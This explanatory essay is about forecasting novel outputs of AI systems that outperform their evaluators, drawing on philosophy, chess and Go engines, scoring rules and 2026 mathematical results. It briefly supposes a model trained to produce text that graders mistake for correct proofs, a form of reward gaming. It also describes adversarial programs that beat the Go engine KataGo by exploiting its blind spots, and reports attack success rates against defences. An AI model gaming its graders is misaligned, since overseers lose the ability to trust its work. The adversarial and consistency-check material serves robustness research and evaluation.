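# Forecasting the novel outputs of AI systems more capable than their evaluators

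## What it means to predict an output you could not produce

Forecasting the output of an AI system means stating in advance what the system will do, in a form that later events can confirm or refute. An evaluator is any person, team or program that judges or forecasts what an AI system will do, including developers, regulators, safety researchers and customers. Forecasting is fairly ordinary when the evaluator could have done the system's work. It is harder when the system is more capable than the evaluator and produces novel outputs, meaning outputs the evaluator would not have listed in advance or would have thought extremely unlikely. Examples include the moves of a chess engine that beats its own programmers and a model's proof of a theorem that its developers could not prove.

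Part of the difficulty is logical, because an evaluator who could write out an AI system's proof beforehand would already have the proof. Philosophers worked out this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Their versions deserve careful reading because people often think the argument covers more than it does.

### An exact prediction of a new idea is already that idea

Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories, such as Marx's, that claim to find laws of historical development. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out its five steps: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history; nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow; so nobody can predict the course of history; so there can be no theoretical history to match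 theoretical physics; and so the historicist's project fails. The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Popper justified simply by saying that we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub. Nobody will invent the wheel after that, because the forecaster has just invented it by describing it. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* gives a similar example from physics. Predicting general relativity in 1901, in enough detail to say what it was, would have required Einstein's field equations.

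This establishes only a narrow point. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years. The difference between predicting a discovery and making it is especially clear in mathematics, because the statement of a theorem comes before its proof. Without having a proof, mathematicians could argue for generations about whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859.

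Popper limited the scope of his own argument. He admitted that his remark about today and tomorrow was not a logical proof, and said he had given one elsewhere. According to his preface, as quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the full proof is about a predictor, human or machine, trying to predict *its own* future results. An evaluator and an AI system are separate parties, and a result about self-prediction does not rule out one machine predicting another. For example, a second copy of a model, given the same input and random numbers, will produce the same output, apart from small hardware effects. Popper also exempted conditional predictions such as those economists make. *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* goes further, limiting the arguments to particular discoveries and leaving many other questions about future science open. Sandberg (2021),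 in *Popper vs macrohistory*, also holds that Popper's critique goes too far.

Still, an unforeseen discovery can make a forecast wrong even if the forecast doesn't mention any discovery. McDonough's example is Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from population growth and a finite supply of resources. The forecast failed because people later learned to grow more food and manage land better, which Malthus had no way to foresee. Similarly, an evaluator who predicts that a model will not prove some theorem, on the ground that no known technique can prove it, could be wrong because the model finds a new technique.

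*Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023) presents a separate argument, about justification, before replying to the tradition as a whole. If a theory implies a discovery that we do not yet believe in, the argument goes, we lack sufficient reason to believe the theory, and once the discovery has given us that reason, it is too late to predict it. This looks too strong as a general claim. In 1846 astronomers used Newton's mechanics, which they had plenty of other reasons to trust, to predict an unseen planet's position, and observers found Neptune close to it. But the argument does show that a forecast needs grounds, which a lucky guess lacks. An evaluator who does not know enough about the problem may find those grounds in knowledge of the system, such as its training, its record or its behaviour yesterday.

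### Lovelace's objection and Turing's surprise

An older view implies that novel outputs should not exist. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, writing about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, said that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If so, whoever wrote the orders would know what to expect.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing answered the claim that machines cannot surprise us by saying that they frequently surprised him. He explained that he often had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought this claim rests on the mistaken assumption that a mind which learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were true, nobody would need to work out a proof. A person can write a set of instructions without knowing everything that follows from them,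 just as a person can know the axioms without knowing a theorem they imply.

Machines surprised Turing partly because he made his predictions in haste. Current AI systems can also surprise people because developers do not write out the rules that a trained network follows. Turing expected this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it.

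### Four kinds of forecast

Suppose a developer asks a model to prove an unproved theorem. A content forecast specifies the exact text of the output, or at least its sequence of lemmas. A forecast of kind places the output in a class, for instance that the proof will go by induction or run past ten pages. A rate forecast gives the frequency of a defined kind of output, for example that 30 of the answers to 1,000 requests like this one will cite a lemma that does not exist. An outcome forecast specifies the result without the steps that lead to it, for example that a proof checker (a program that verifies every line of a formal proof) will accept the answer.

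The argument about the wheel applies to content forecasts but not to the others, at least at first. A forecast of kind can become so specific that it turns into the idea itself. For example, "The proof will use Fourier analysis" reveals little of the argument, but if the forecast also said which function to transform and which bound to apply, a good mathematician could complete the proof.

A forecast gives less information when it avoids the content of the output. *The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012) treats this as part of a general principle that, other things being equal, more informative forecasts are less secure. Rescher uses the example of estimating a tree's height. We estimate that it is about 25 feet tall, are quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and are completely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. An evaluator can always be right about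 a model by predicting very little, such as "the answer will be in English", so we can't interpret a forecasting record without knowing how much the forecasts ruled out.

Predicting an output is also different from producing it and from recognising that it is good. Anyone who can predict the model's proof word for word can produce it by writing the prediction down, but a mathematician who can prove the theorem may have no idea which of six possible proofs the model will give. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar observation about chess in 2008. To foresee every move of a strong opponent, you would also have to foresee the opponent's mistakes, which makes the problem one of psychology.

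Recognizing a correct output is often much easier than producing or predicting it. Few people can factor 8,633 in their heads, but most can check on paper that it equals 89 times 97. A proof checker can verify a formal proof even when the user could not follow the argument. No such checker exists for a business plan or a research proposal.

### Vingean uncertainty

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, replying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot write out the thoughts of a character much cleverer than the author. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, generalizes this to say that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The entry limits the claim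 to domains too complicated for perfect play and to cases where the less intelligent agent has no machine aid.

Vingean uncertainty means being confident about the result without knowing the moves that will lead to it. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave the example of a chess game against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Yudkowsky, a weak player, could not predict Kasparov's next move but could say with great confidence who would win.

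Yudkowsky's thought experiment shows that this is more than ignorance plus respect for champions. Suppose he assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make in any given chess position, and a computer opponent picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On every turn, his forecast for the computer is identical to his forecast for Kasparov. Yet he expects to beat the computer easily and lose badly to Kasparov.

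The same move-by-move forecasts can go with opposite forecasts of the result because a list of probabilities for the next move leaves out how the moves relate to winning. Kasparov picks the move he judges best, so if he plays something that Yudkowsky gave a 1% chance, the likeliest explanation is that the move is stronger than it looked. When the computer plays the same move, it has picked an unlikely move at random, and the move is probably as bad as it looked. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could in principle find this difference by working through every possible game. Nobody can do that, so the belief "Kasparov plays to win, and plays well" adds information that the move forecasts lack.

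The same is true of simple systems. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, a forecaster can predict the room's temperature next Tuesday well, but can only poorly predict when the heating will switch on. To predict the outcome, the forecaster needs to know the target and have evidence that the system can reach it. In chess, the rules define winning, and Kasparov's record was evidence that he could win. The target is less clear for the model with the theorem. Training may have rewarded correct proofs, or text that graders took for correct proofs. These two possibilities support different forecasts of the outcome, even if the model's ability is the same.

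### Strategies outside the evaluator's imagination

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) names a related condition in which an evaluator cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind. The condition is always relative to a domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game but easily containable in the physical world, since the novice knows that it will not reach out and tip the board over. The problem disappears in a small enough game, such as tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy, however capable that player is in other domains.

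Superior intelligence is one source of uncontainability, and Yudkowsky allowed for others. A program that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching possibilities they rarely consider.

In the strong form, the agent uses facts the evaluator lacks, so the evaluator could not predict a winning strategy and would not recognise one on seeing it. Yudkowsky's example is people in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They could have understood a scheme for running river water over nearby surfaces. They could not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lacked the physics that explains why it works. The example assumes that nobody switches the machine on, since an eleventh-century householder could have judged a running air conditioner by feeling the cool air.

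### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to make the limit formal. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take towards its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction and takes a few lines:

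1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. The supposition is false.

The proof refutes only the supposition that a person could accurately predict every decision. A person who foresaw nine decisions in ten could not make all the same decisions, so step 2 would fail and no contradiction would follow. Being smarter in general also doesn't mean being smarter at everything. For example, people can predict at least that a superintelligence will draw a well-played game of tic-tac-toe.

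Step 2 also depends on what the person is allowed to use. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, exactly by doing all its calculations on paper. That is right in principle, but a language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to get the first one. So the proof must specify that the person makes the prediction "unaided" and "in time". An evaluator with a second computer is bound by neither restriction and can get an exact copy of the answer without understanding any of it.

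With those repairs, the proof seems sound. It closely resembles the argument about the wheel, and it concerns the content of outputs. Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, which allows rate forecasts, and notes that the programmers of game-playing systems could predict that their programs would try to win.

Two of Yampolskiy's further claims look weaker. The first is a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the intelligence gap between predictor and predicted. But a much more intelligent player need not be surprising at tic-tac-toe, and Yudkowsky's less competent program can be surprising because its strategies are unfamiliar. The second is that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever. That may be true, but it does not follow from his proof of unpredictability, because we can know that every output will have some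 property without knowing what any output will be. For example, if a developer publishes only what a correct proof checker accepts, it will never publish an invalid formal proof, whatever the model writes.

### Running the system, and looking inside it

Running the system means giving the model chosen inputs and observing its outputs before relying on it. Yampolskiy cites two ideas that seem to make this unavoidable. Under Rice's theorem, no general method can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Under Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, the only way to learn what some processes do is to carry them out. Neither idea proves that a particular model has to be run. A method that fails on some programs may work on the one that matters, and Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld in which irreducible processes became predictable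 once the researchers ignored the fine detail. Running the system gives an evaluator the exact output on the inputs tried and a sample from which to estimate the rest, but the sample can miss rare behaviour. If a model invents a lemma in one answer out of 100, there is about a 5% chance that 300 independent test answers will contain no invented lemma.

A mechanistic test predicts what a model will do using its weights (its parameters) or internal activity, and not only its outputs. For example, an evaluator might train a small classifier on the network's internal activity as it reads a theorem, to estimate the chance of a correct proof before the model starts writing. Such a test is partial when it covers only some of the mechanism, and this classifier covers very little. It may detect that the theorem resembles ones the model has proved before, without providing any information about how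 the proof will go. The hope behind such work is old. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as saying that we may be able to predict the consequences of running an agent "by inspecting its design". Deep Blue's builders could inspect its design because they had written it, but the design of a trained network has to be worked out before anyone can inspect it.

### Scoring a forecast

Probabilistic forecasts need a scoring rule because good calibration is not enough. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone can achieve this in chess by giving each legal move the same probability, such as 1/37 when there are 37 moves. Exactly one move will be played, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it doesn't show which moves are more likely.

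Suppose a model tries five theorems. Before it starts, a forecaster gives the chance that it will prove each one.

| Theorem | Forecast | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | proved | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | proved | 0.04 |
| C | 0.4 | proved | 0.36 |
| D | 0.5 | not proved | 0.25 |
| E | 0.1 | not proved | 0.01 |

The Brier score is the mean of the last column, 0.134. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and forecasting a 50% chance every time scores 0.25. To judge 0.134, we need a baseline, a simple prediction that a forecasting method must beat to be worth using. If an earlier model proved three of five similar theorems, the "no change" baseline is to forecast a 60% chance each time. That scores 0.24, so the forecaster did better than the baseline.

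The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a random positive case a higher number than a random negative one. Three proved theorems and two unproved ones form six pairs of one proved and one unproved theorem. The forecaster ranks every pair correctly except C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

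A forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the forecaster had halved every number in the table, the order and the AUROC of 0.83 would be unchanged, but the Brier score would rise to about 0.27, worse than the baseline. Those forecasts would still help someone choose which theorem to try first, but they would mislead someone deciding whether the model is good enough to buy. The reverse can happen with rare events. If a model invents a lemma in one answer out of 1,000, a forecaster who says "never" every time gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.001 but an AUROC of 0.5, because the forecaster does no better than chance at telling risky requests from safe ones.

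All of these scores describe the cases on which the evaluator computed them, so they may not hold under distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives later. Suppose the evaluator tests the model on textbook theorems, finds invented lemmas in 2% of answers, and forecasts 2% from then on. That forecast scores about 0.02 on more textbook theorems. If users then bring open problems, where the rate is 20%, ten times the forecast, the same forecast scores 0.19, while a forecast of 20% would score 0.16.

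## Chess and Go engines: predictable results, unpredictable moves

Chess players have had a formula for forecasting results for decades. It comes from the rating system of the physicist Arpad Elo, in which players gain points when they do better than expected and lose points when they do worse. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, put masters at 2200 or above and world champions since Bobby Fischer at around 2800. If one player's rating is Δ points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

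E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a gap of 400 points this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The only inputs are the two ratings, so a person who has never seen a chessboard can make the forecast.

The forecast gives only an expected score, so 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) notes that in practice weaker players score a few percentage points more than the formula predicts, and cites the explanation that the ratings are uncertain.

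Chess engines now have ratings far above any human's. CCRL (2026), a rating list for chess programs, rated the engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May 2026. The list uses only games between programs, so its ratings aren't on the human scale. It is still safe to conclude that Stockfish would win a match against a world champion, but the gap between 3792 and a champion's 2800 doesn't support a forecast as precise as a score of 0.997.

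Outcome forecasts were much harder when the two sides were close. IBM's Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996, and an upgraded version beat him by 3½–2½ in 1997. The Chessprogramming wiki gives a formula for the rating difference implied by a score, Δ = 400 log10(E / (1 − E)), where E is the fraction of points scored. By this formula, Deep Blue was about 120 points weaker than Kasparov in the first match and about 58 points stronger in the second, but six games are too few for either estimate to be reliable. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* points out that the builders of chess machines rarely got to play top humans, so they had to estimate their machines' human ratings by other means.

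### How often strong players choose the engine's move

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, has spent years comparing human moves with engine moves, partly to investigate suspected cheating. He and Haworth ran the engine Rybka 3 on thousands of tournament positions and recorded its evaluation of up to 50 legal moves in each. Their main principle is that people are more likely to find the best move when it stands out. If five moves are equally good, a player should choose each with a probability of about 20%.

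They turned this into a formula. A move that is worse than the best one by δ (in pawns, after some rescaling) gets a weight y = e^(−(δ/s)^c). Its probability is then p0^(1/y), where p0 is the probability of the best move, and the probabilities must add up to one. Here s reflects how small a difference the player can detect, and c how consistently the player avoids worse moves. For players of different strengths, s ranged from roughly 0.07 to 0.16 and c from roughly 0.43 to 0.545.

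Suppose s is 0.1, c is 0.5 and there are three legal moves. If all three are equally good, the model assigns each a probability of one third. If two are each a tenth of a pawn worse than the best move, the best move gets about 57%. If they are a full pawn worse, it gets about 89%. Any overall match rate therefore combines positions that differ widely in how many players would agree on a move, from nearly all to hardly any. In whole tournament games, elite grandmasters generally choose a strong engine's first choice somewhat more than half the time, a figure that includes many obvious recaptures.

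The rates in Go are lower. Live in the Future, citing Korean league data, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, matches the engine KataGo on 37.5% of moves, against a professional average of 28.5%. If matches were independent and the rate stayed the same, Shin would match ten moves in a row about once in 18,000 tries, and professional games often run past 200 moves.

Match rates only approximate how well people can forecast an engine's moves, because players pick the move they think is best, not the one they think the engine would play. Someone trying only to guess the engine's move might do better by learning the patterns in its play. But Regan and colleagues found that humans steer games into positions with fewer reasonable moves than computers do when playing each other, so match rates from human games may overstate how well people can predict engines. Match rates also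 partly reflect study of earlier engine output, since Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals training daily by replicating AI moves.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board.

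Experts forecast the result of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol poorly. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 the previous October, but strong players had found errors in its play. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer expected Lee to win. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were equal. AlphaGo won 4–1. The October games were poor evidence by then because DeepMind had kept training the program, which had become much stronger.

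In the second game, which it won, AlphaGo placed its stone for move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, higher than was conventional. One commentator called the move very strange and another thought it was a mistake. Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), also records the experts' surprise at AlphaGo's play that day. Fan Hui, who had become an adviser to DeepMind, was puzzled too, but after about ten seconds he saw how the move connected with the stones already on the board.

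According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move. It could estimate this because DeepMind had trained one of its networks to predict strong human players' moves. The figure is a forecast about people, though it is often repeated as if it measured how unlikely AlphaGo was to play the move. AlphaGo's training against itself and its search through possible continuations had led it to depart from what a human would do.

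AlphaGo's builders knew how they had trained it and how well it had done in tests, so they had grounds to expect strong play, but they did not foresee move 37. David Silver, who led the project, reviewed the program's calculations after the game. To predict the move, the team would have had to run AlphaGo on that position in advance, and nobody knew the position would arise.

Humans can play unlikely moves too. In game four, Lee's move 78, which Google DeepMind also puts at one in 10,000, led to his only win. As with Kasparov's surprising moves, a viewer who trusted AlphaGo's strength had reason to suspect that move 37 was better than it looked, but that trust then rested on one win against Lee.

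### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Experts can sometimes learn to find moves that they would not have foreseen. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for "concepts", meaning units of useful knowledge that can be taught to another player or program.

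The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. For each one, they compared the line of play selected by AlphaZero's search with inferior lines from the same search. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, given by a vector v, that separated the two. The vector had to satisfy v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the selected line and z⁻ is the activity along an inferior one. Of the vectors that did, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours vectors with few nonzero entries.

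Many of these directions would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions to see whether it could learn each concept, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activity from human games could account for those concepts about as well as activity from AlphaZero's own games.

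Four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700, then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each. They first tried to find the best move unaided. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
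| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back. That pawn move weakened Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the line. The grandmaster found none of the four moves for that concept before studying it and two afterwards.

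Each player saw only 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, so the percentage gains amount to only five, three, two and one extra correct answers. Together the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, which means they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves just after studying the ideas behind them. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, and the final set could have been easier. Still, all four improved, and their comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans. In the final phase, they also often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

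Something similar may have happened across professional Go. Shin, Kim and van Opheusden (2023) found that human decisions improved after superhuman programs arrived, and that players made more moves with no precedent in the historical record. Scientific American reports that decision quality in their data had been fairly flat for 66 years before it began to climb after 2016–2017. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a Go player writing as tuesdaybornwhale objects that professionals may just have memorised the engines' openings. The researchers tested for memorisation and concluded that it was an unlikely explanation, but tuesdaybornwhale finds none of their rebuttals convincing. Memorisation would help with forecasting only until the game left the memorised lines.

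### A handicap match in 2026

Both possibilities occurred in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Shin lost the first game, in which KataGo's second move was an unconventional approach to one of his corner stones. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes Shin as saying that the move may have lost KataGo about a point but made a month of preparation useless. In the second game, the players followed a corner sequence familiar from earlier AI play. Shin played more than 50 moves of it without an error, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and won by 4.5 points. He also won the third game.

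Forecasts of the outcome disagreed widely. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that broadcast win-probability models gave Shin a 99% chance at the start, although he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with two stones. Lantz's *go lives* reports that the engine FineArt won about 90% of casual games in which it gave professionals two stones. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts thought even one win for Shin would be a success.

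The 99% figure probably estimated how often a player of engine strength would win with Shin's head start, rather than how often Shin would, because models like these usually learn from games that an engine plays against itself. The FineArt record was more relevant, but it came from a different engine and from games at one minute per move, whereas Shin had hours. Over the three games, a constant 99% forecast for Shin has a Brier score of 0.33 and a constant 10% forecast scores 0.54, both worse than the 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast. Three games are too few to settle which method is better in general, but they show that confident forecasts in either direction can score worse than 50% when a handicap makes the contest close.

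### The outcome forecast fails against KataGo

KataGo can also lose without giving a handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their programs played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own side of those games. They also used KataGo's network to predict its replies while searching for moves.

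Their first successful program tricked KataGo into ending the game early under a scoring rule for computer Go, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a second program, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human.

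The attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Yet under Elo's formula, its 97% score implies that it is about 600 points stronger than KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo gives each player a single number, which works only if strength is roughly transitive, meaning that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also tend to beat weaker ones. Forecasters who relied on KataGo's record were extrapolating from ordinary opponents to one that had searched for KataGo's weaknesses. Human experts later learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

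KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case KataGo's architecture caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

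| Defence | Attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | A new trick involving two "gift" stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
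| Vision transformer | A variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks the defender had already met, and new attacks took more resources to develop. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when that defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But the defenders had learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring dangerous in general. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to deal with.

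An evaluator in 2021 could have run KataGo in a million ordinary games and still wrongly forecast that it would beat any opponent as weak as the program trained to exploit it. Games against that program showed that KataGo could lose. After the three failed defences, the better forecast for a newly patched Go engine is that a determined attacker will find another way to beat it, even though nobody can yet describe the winning moves.

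### Finding errors without knowing the right move

Evaluators can check for mistakes more directly in positions with a known solution. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested KataGo on Go endgame puzzles for which an exact solver can calculate the best move, and the engine scored 90.8%. Most positions are far too complicated for such a solver, and no human can supply the answer either.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gets around this by comparing a model's answers with each other. Each check uses a rule that if inputs stand in a relation P, the correct answers must stand in a relation Q. An evaluator who finds inputs that satisfy P and outputs that break Q knows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one.

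In chess, P can be that two positions are mirror images with the colours swapped, and Q that they have the same value for the player to move. Suppose an engine rates one position at 0.6 and the other at −0.2, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The correct value is the same for both, so whatever it is, at least one rating must be off by 0.4 or more, half the gap between them.

Fluri and colleagues ran four such checks on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, at a superhuman setting. They mirrored positions, and they rotated and reflected boards without pawns, where orientation makes no difference. They played forced moves, where the player has only one legal option and the value shouldn't change. They also played the engine's recommended move, which should leave its evaluation about the same if the recommendation is sound.

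| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large errors are rare in an engine this strong, but some are blatant. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate. A beginner could see that the two estimates are inconsistent without knowing what Black should have played.

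Increasing search eightfold cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When the researchers used an algorithm to evolve positions towards greater inconsistency, instead of testing random pawnless boards, they found up to nine times as many failures. The rates in the table are therefore forecasts for positions drawn in the same way, not for positions that an opponent picks. The checks also miss any error that the engine makes consistently. For example, Leela would pass if it overrated a position and its mirror image by the same amount.

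## Two mathematical results of 2026 and what experts expected

People can forecast separately whether an open conjecture is true, when someone will settle it, and how. AI systems settled two famous conjectures in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which most experts had believed. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Most experts had thought the hypothesis was true, but few had expected a proof before the 2030s.

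### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid does better if we pick a longer distance that occurs more often, then shrink the grid until that distance is 1. In a large grid, a typical point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 32 at distance √1105, because there are four ways to write 1105 as a sum of two squares (one is 4² + 33²). Each way gives eight neighbours, so the shrunken grid has about 16n pairs one unit apart.

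Erdős reached n^(1+C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, by picking better distances as the grid grows. The extra term in the exponent tends to zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3), which is far above the conjectured maximum.

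OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased general-purpose model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that 0.014 works. With that value, n^(1+δ) exceeds the plain grid's 2n only when n is above about 3 × 10^21. But the conjecture concerns n growing without limit, so any fixed δ refutes it.

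The new arrangements come from algebraic number theory, which studies factorisation in number systems that extend the whole numbers. Erdős's grid is already one of these systems, the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into factors in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1, so adding it to any point gives a second point one unit away.

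Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the model's proof. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Choose a number system in which each number corresponds to a list of f complex numbers. For the Gaussian integers, f is 1.
2. Take all the numbers with a fixed denominator whose f entries all lie within a fixed distance of zero. Plot the first entry of each as a point in the plane.
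3. Find numbers whose entries all have length 1. Adding one of these to a point moves it by exactly one unit, and often gives another point in the set. A prime that splits completely has f pairs of factors, and the choices within each pair multiply, so the supply of these numbers can grow exponentially with f.
4. Let f grow while keeping the primes fixed. The set then has roughly A^f points and (AB)^f pairs one unit apart, where A and B are constants greater than 1. If n = A^f, that is n^(1+δ) pairs, with δ = log B / log A.

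The last step needs infinitely many number systems that don't become too sparse as f grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build them. The model's main change to Erdős's approach was to keep the primes fixed and use larger and larger number systems, instead of using more and more primes in one fixed number system.

### Why few people looked for a disproof

Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, writes in the companion paper that mathematicians commonly believed Erdős's bound and that the answer is surprising. OpenAI's announcement cites work that gave some evidence for the bound by showing that it holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove the bound. Erdős consistently believed it, although he offered $500 for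 a proof or a disproof.

The task allowed the model to argue for either answer. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, read the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) and found that a large majority of it was about constructing a counterexample.

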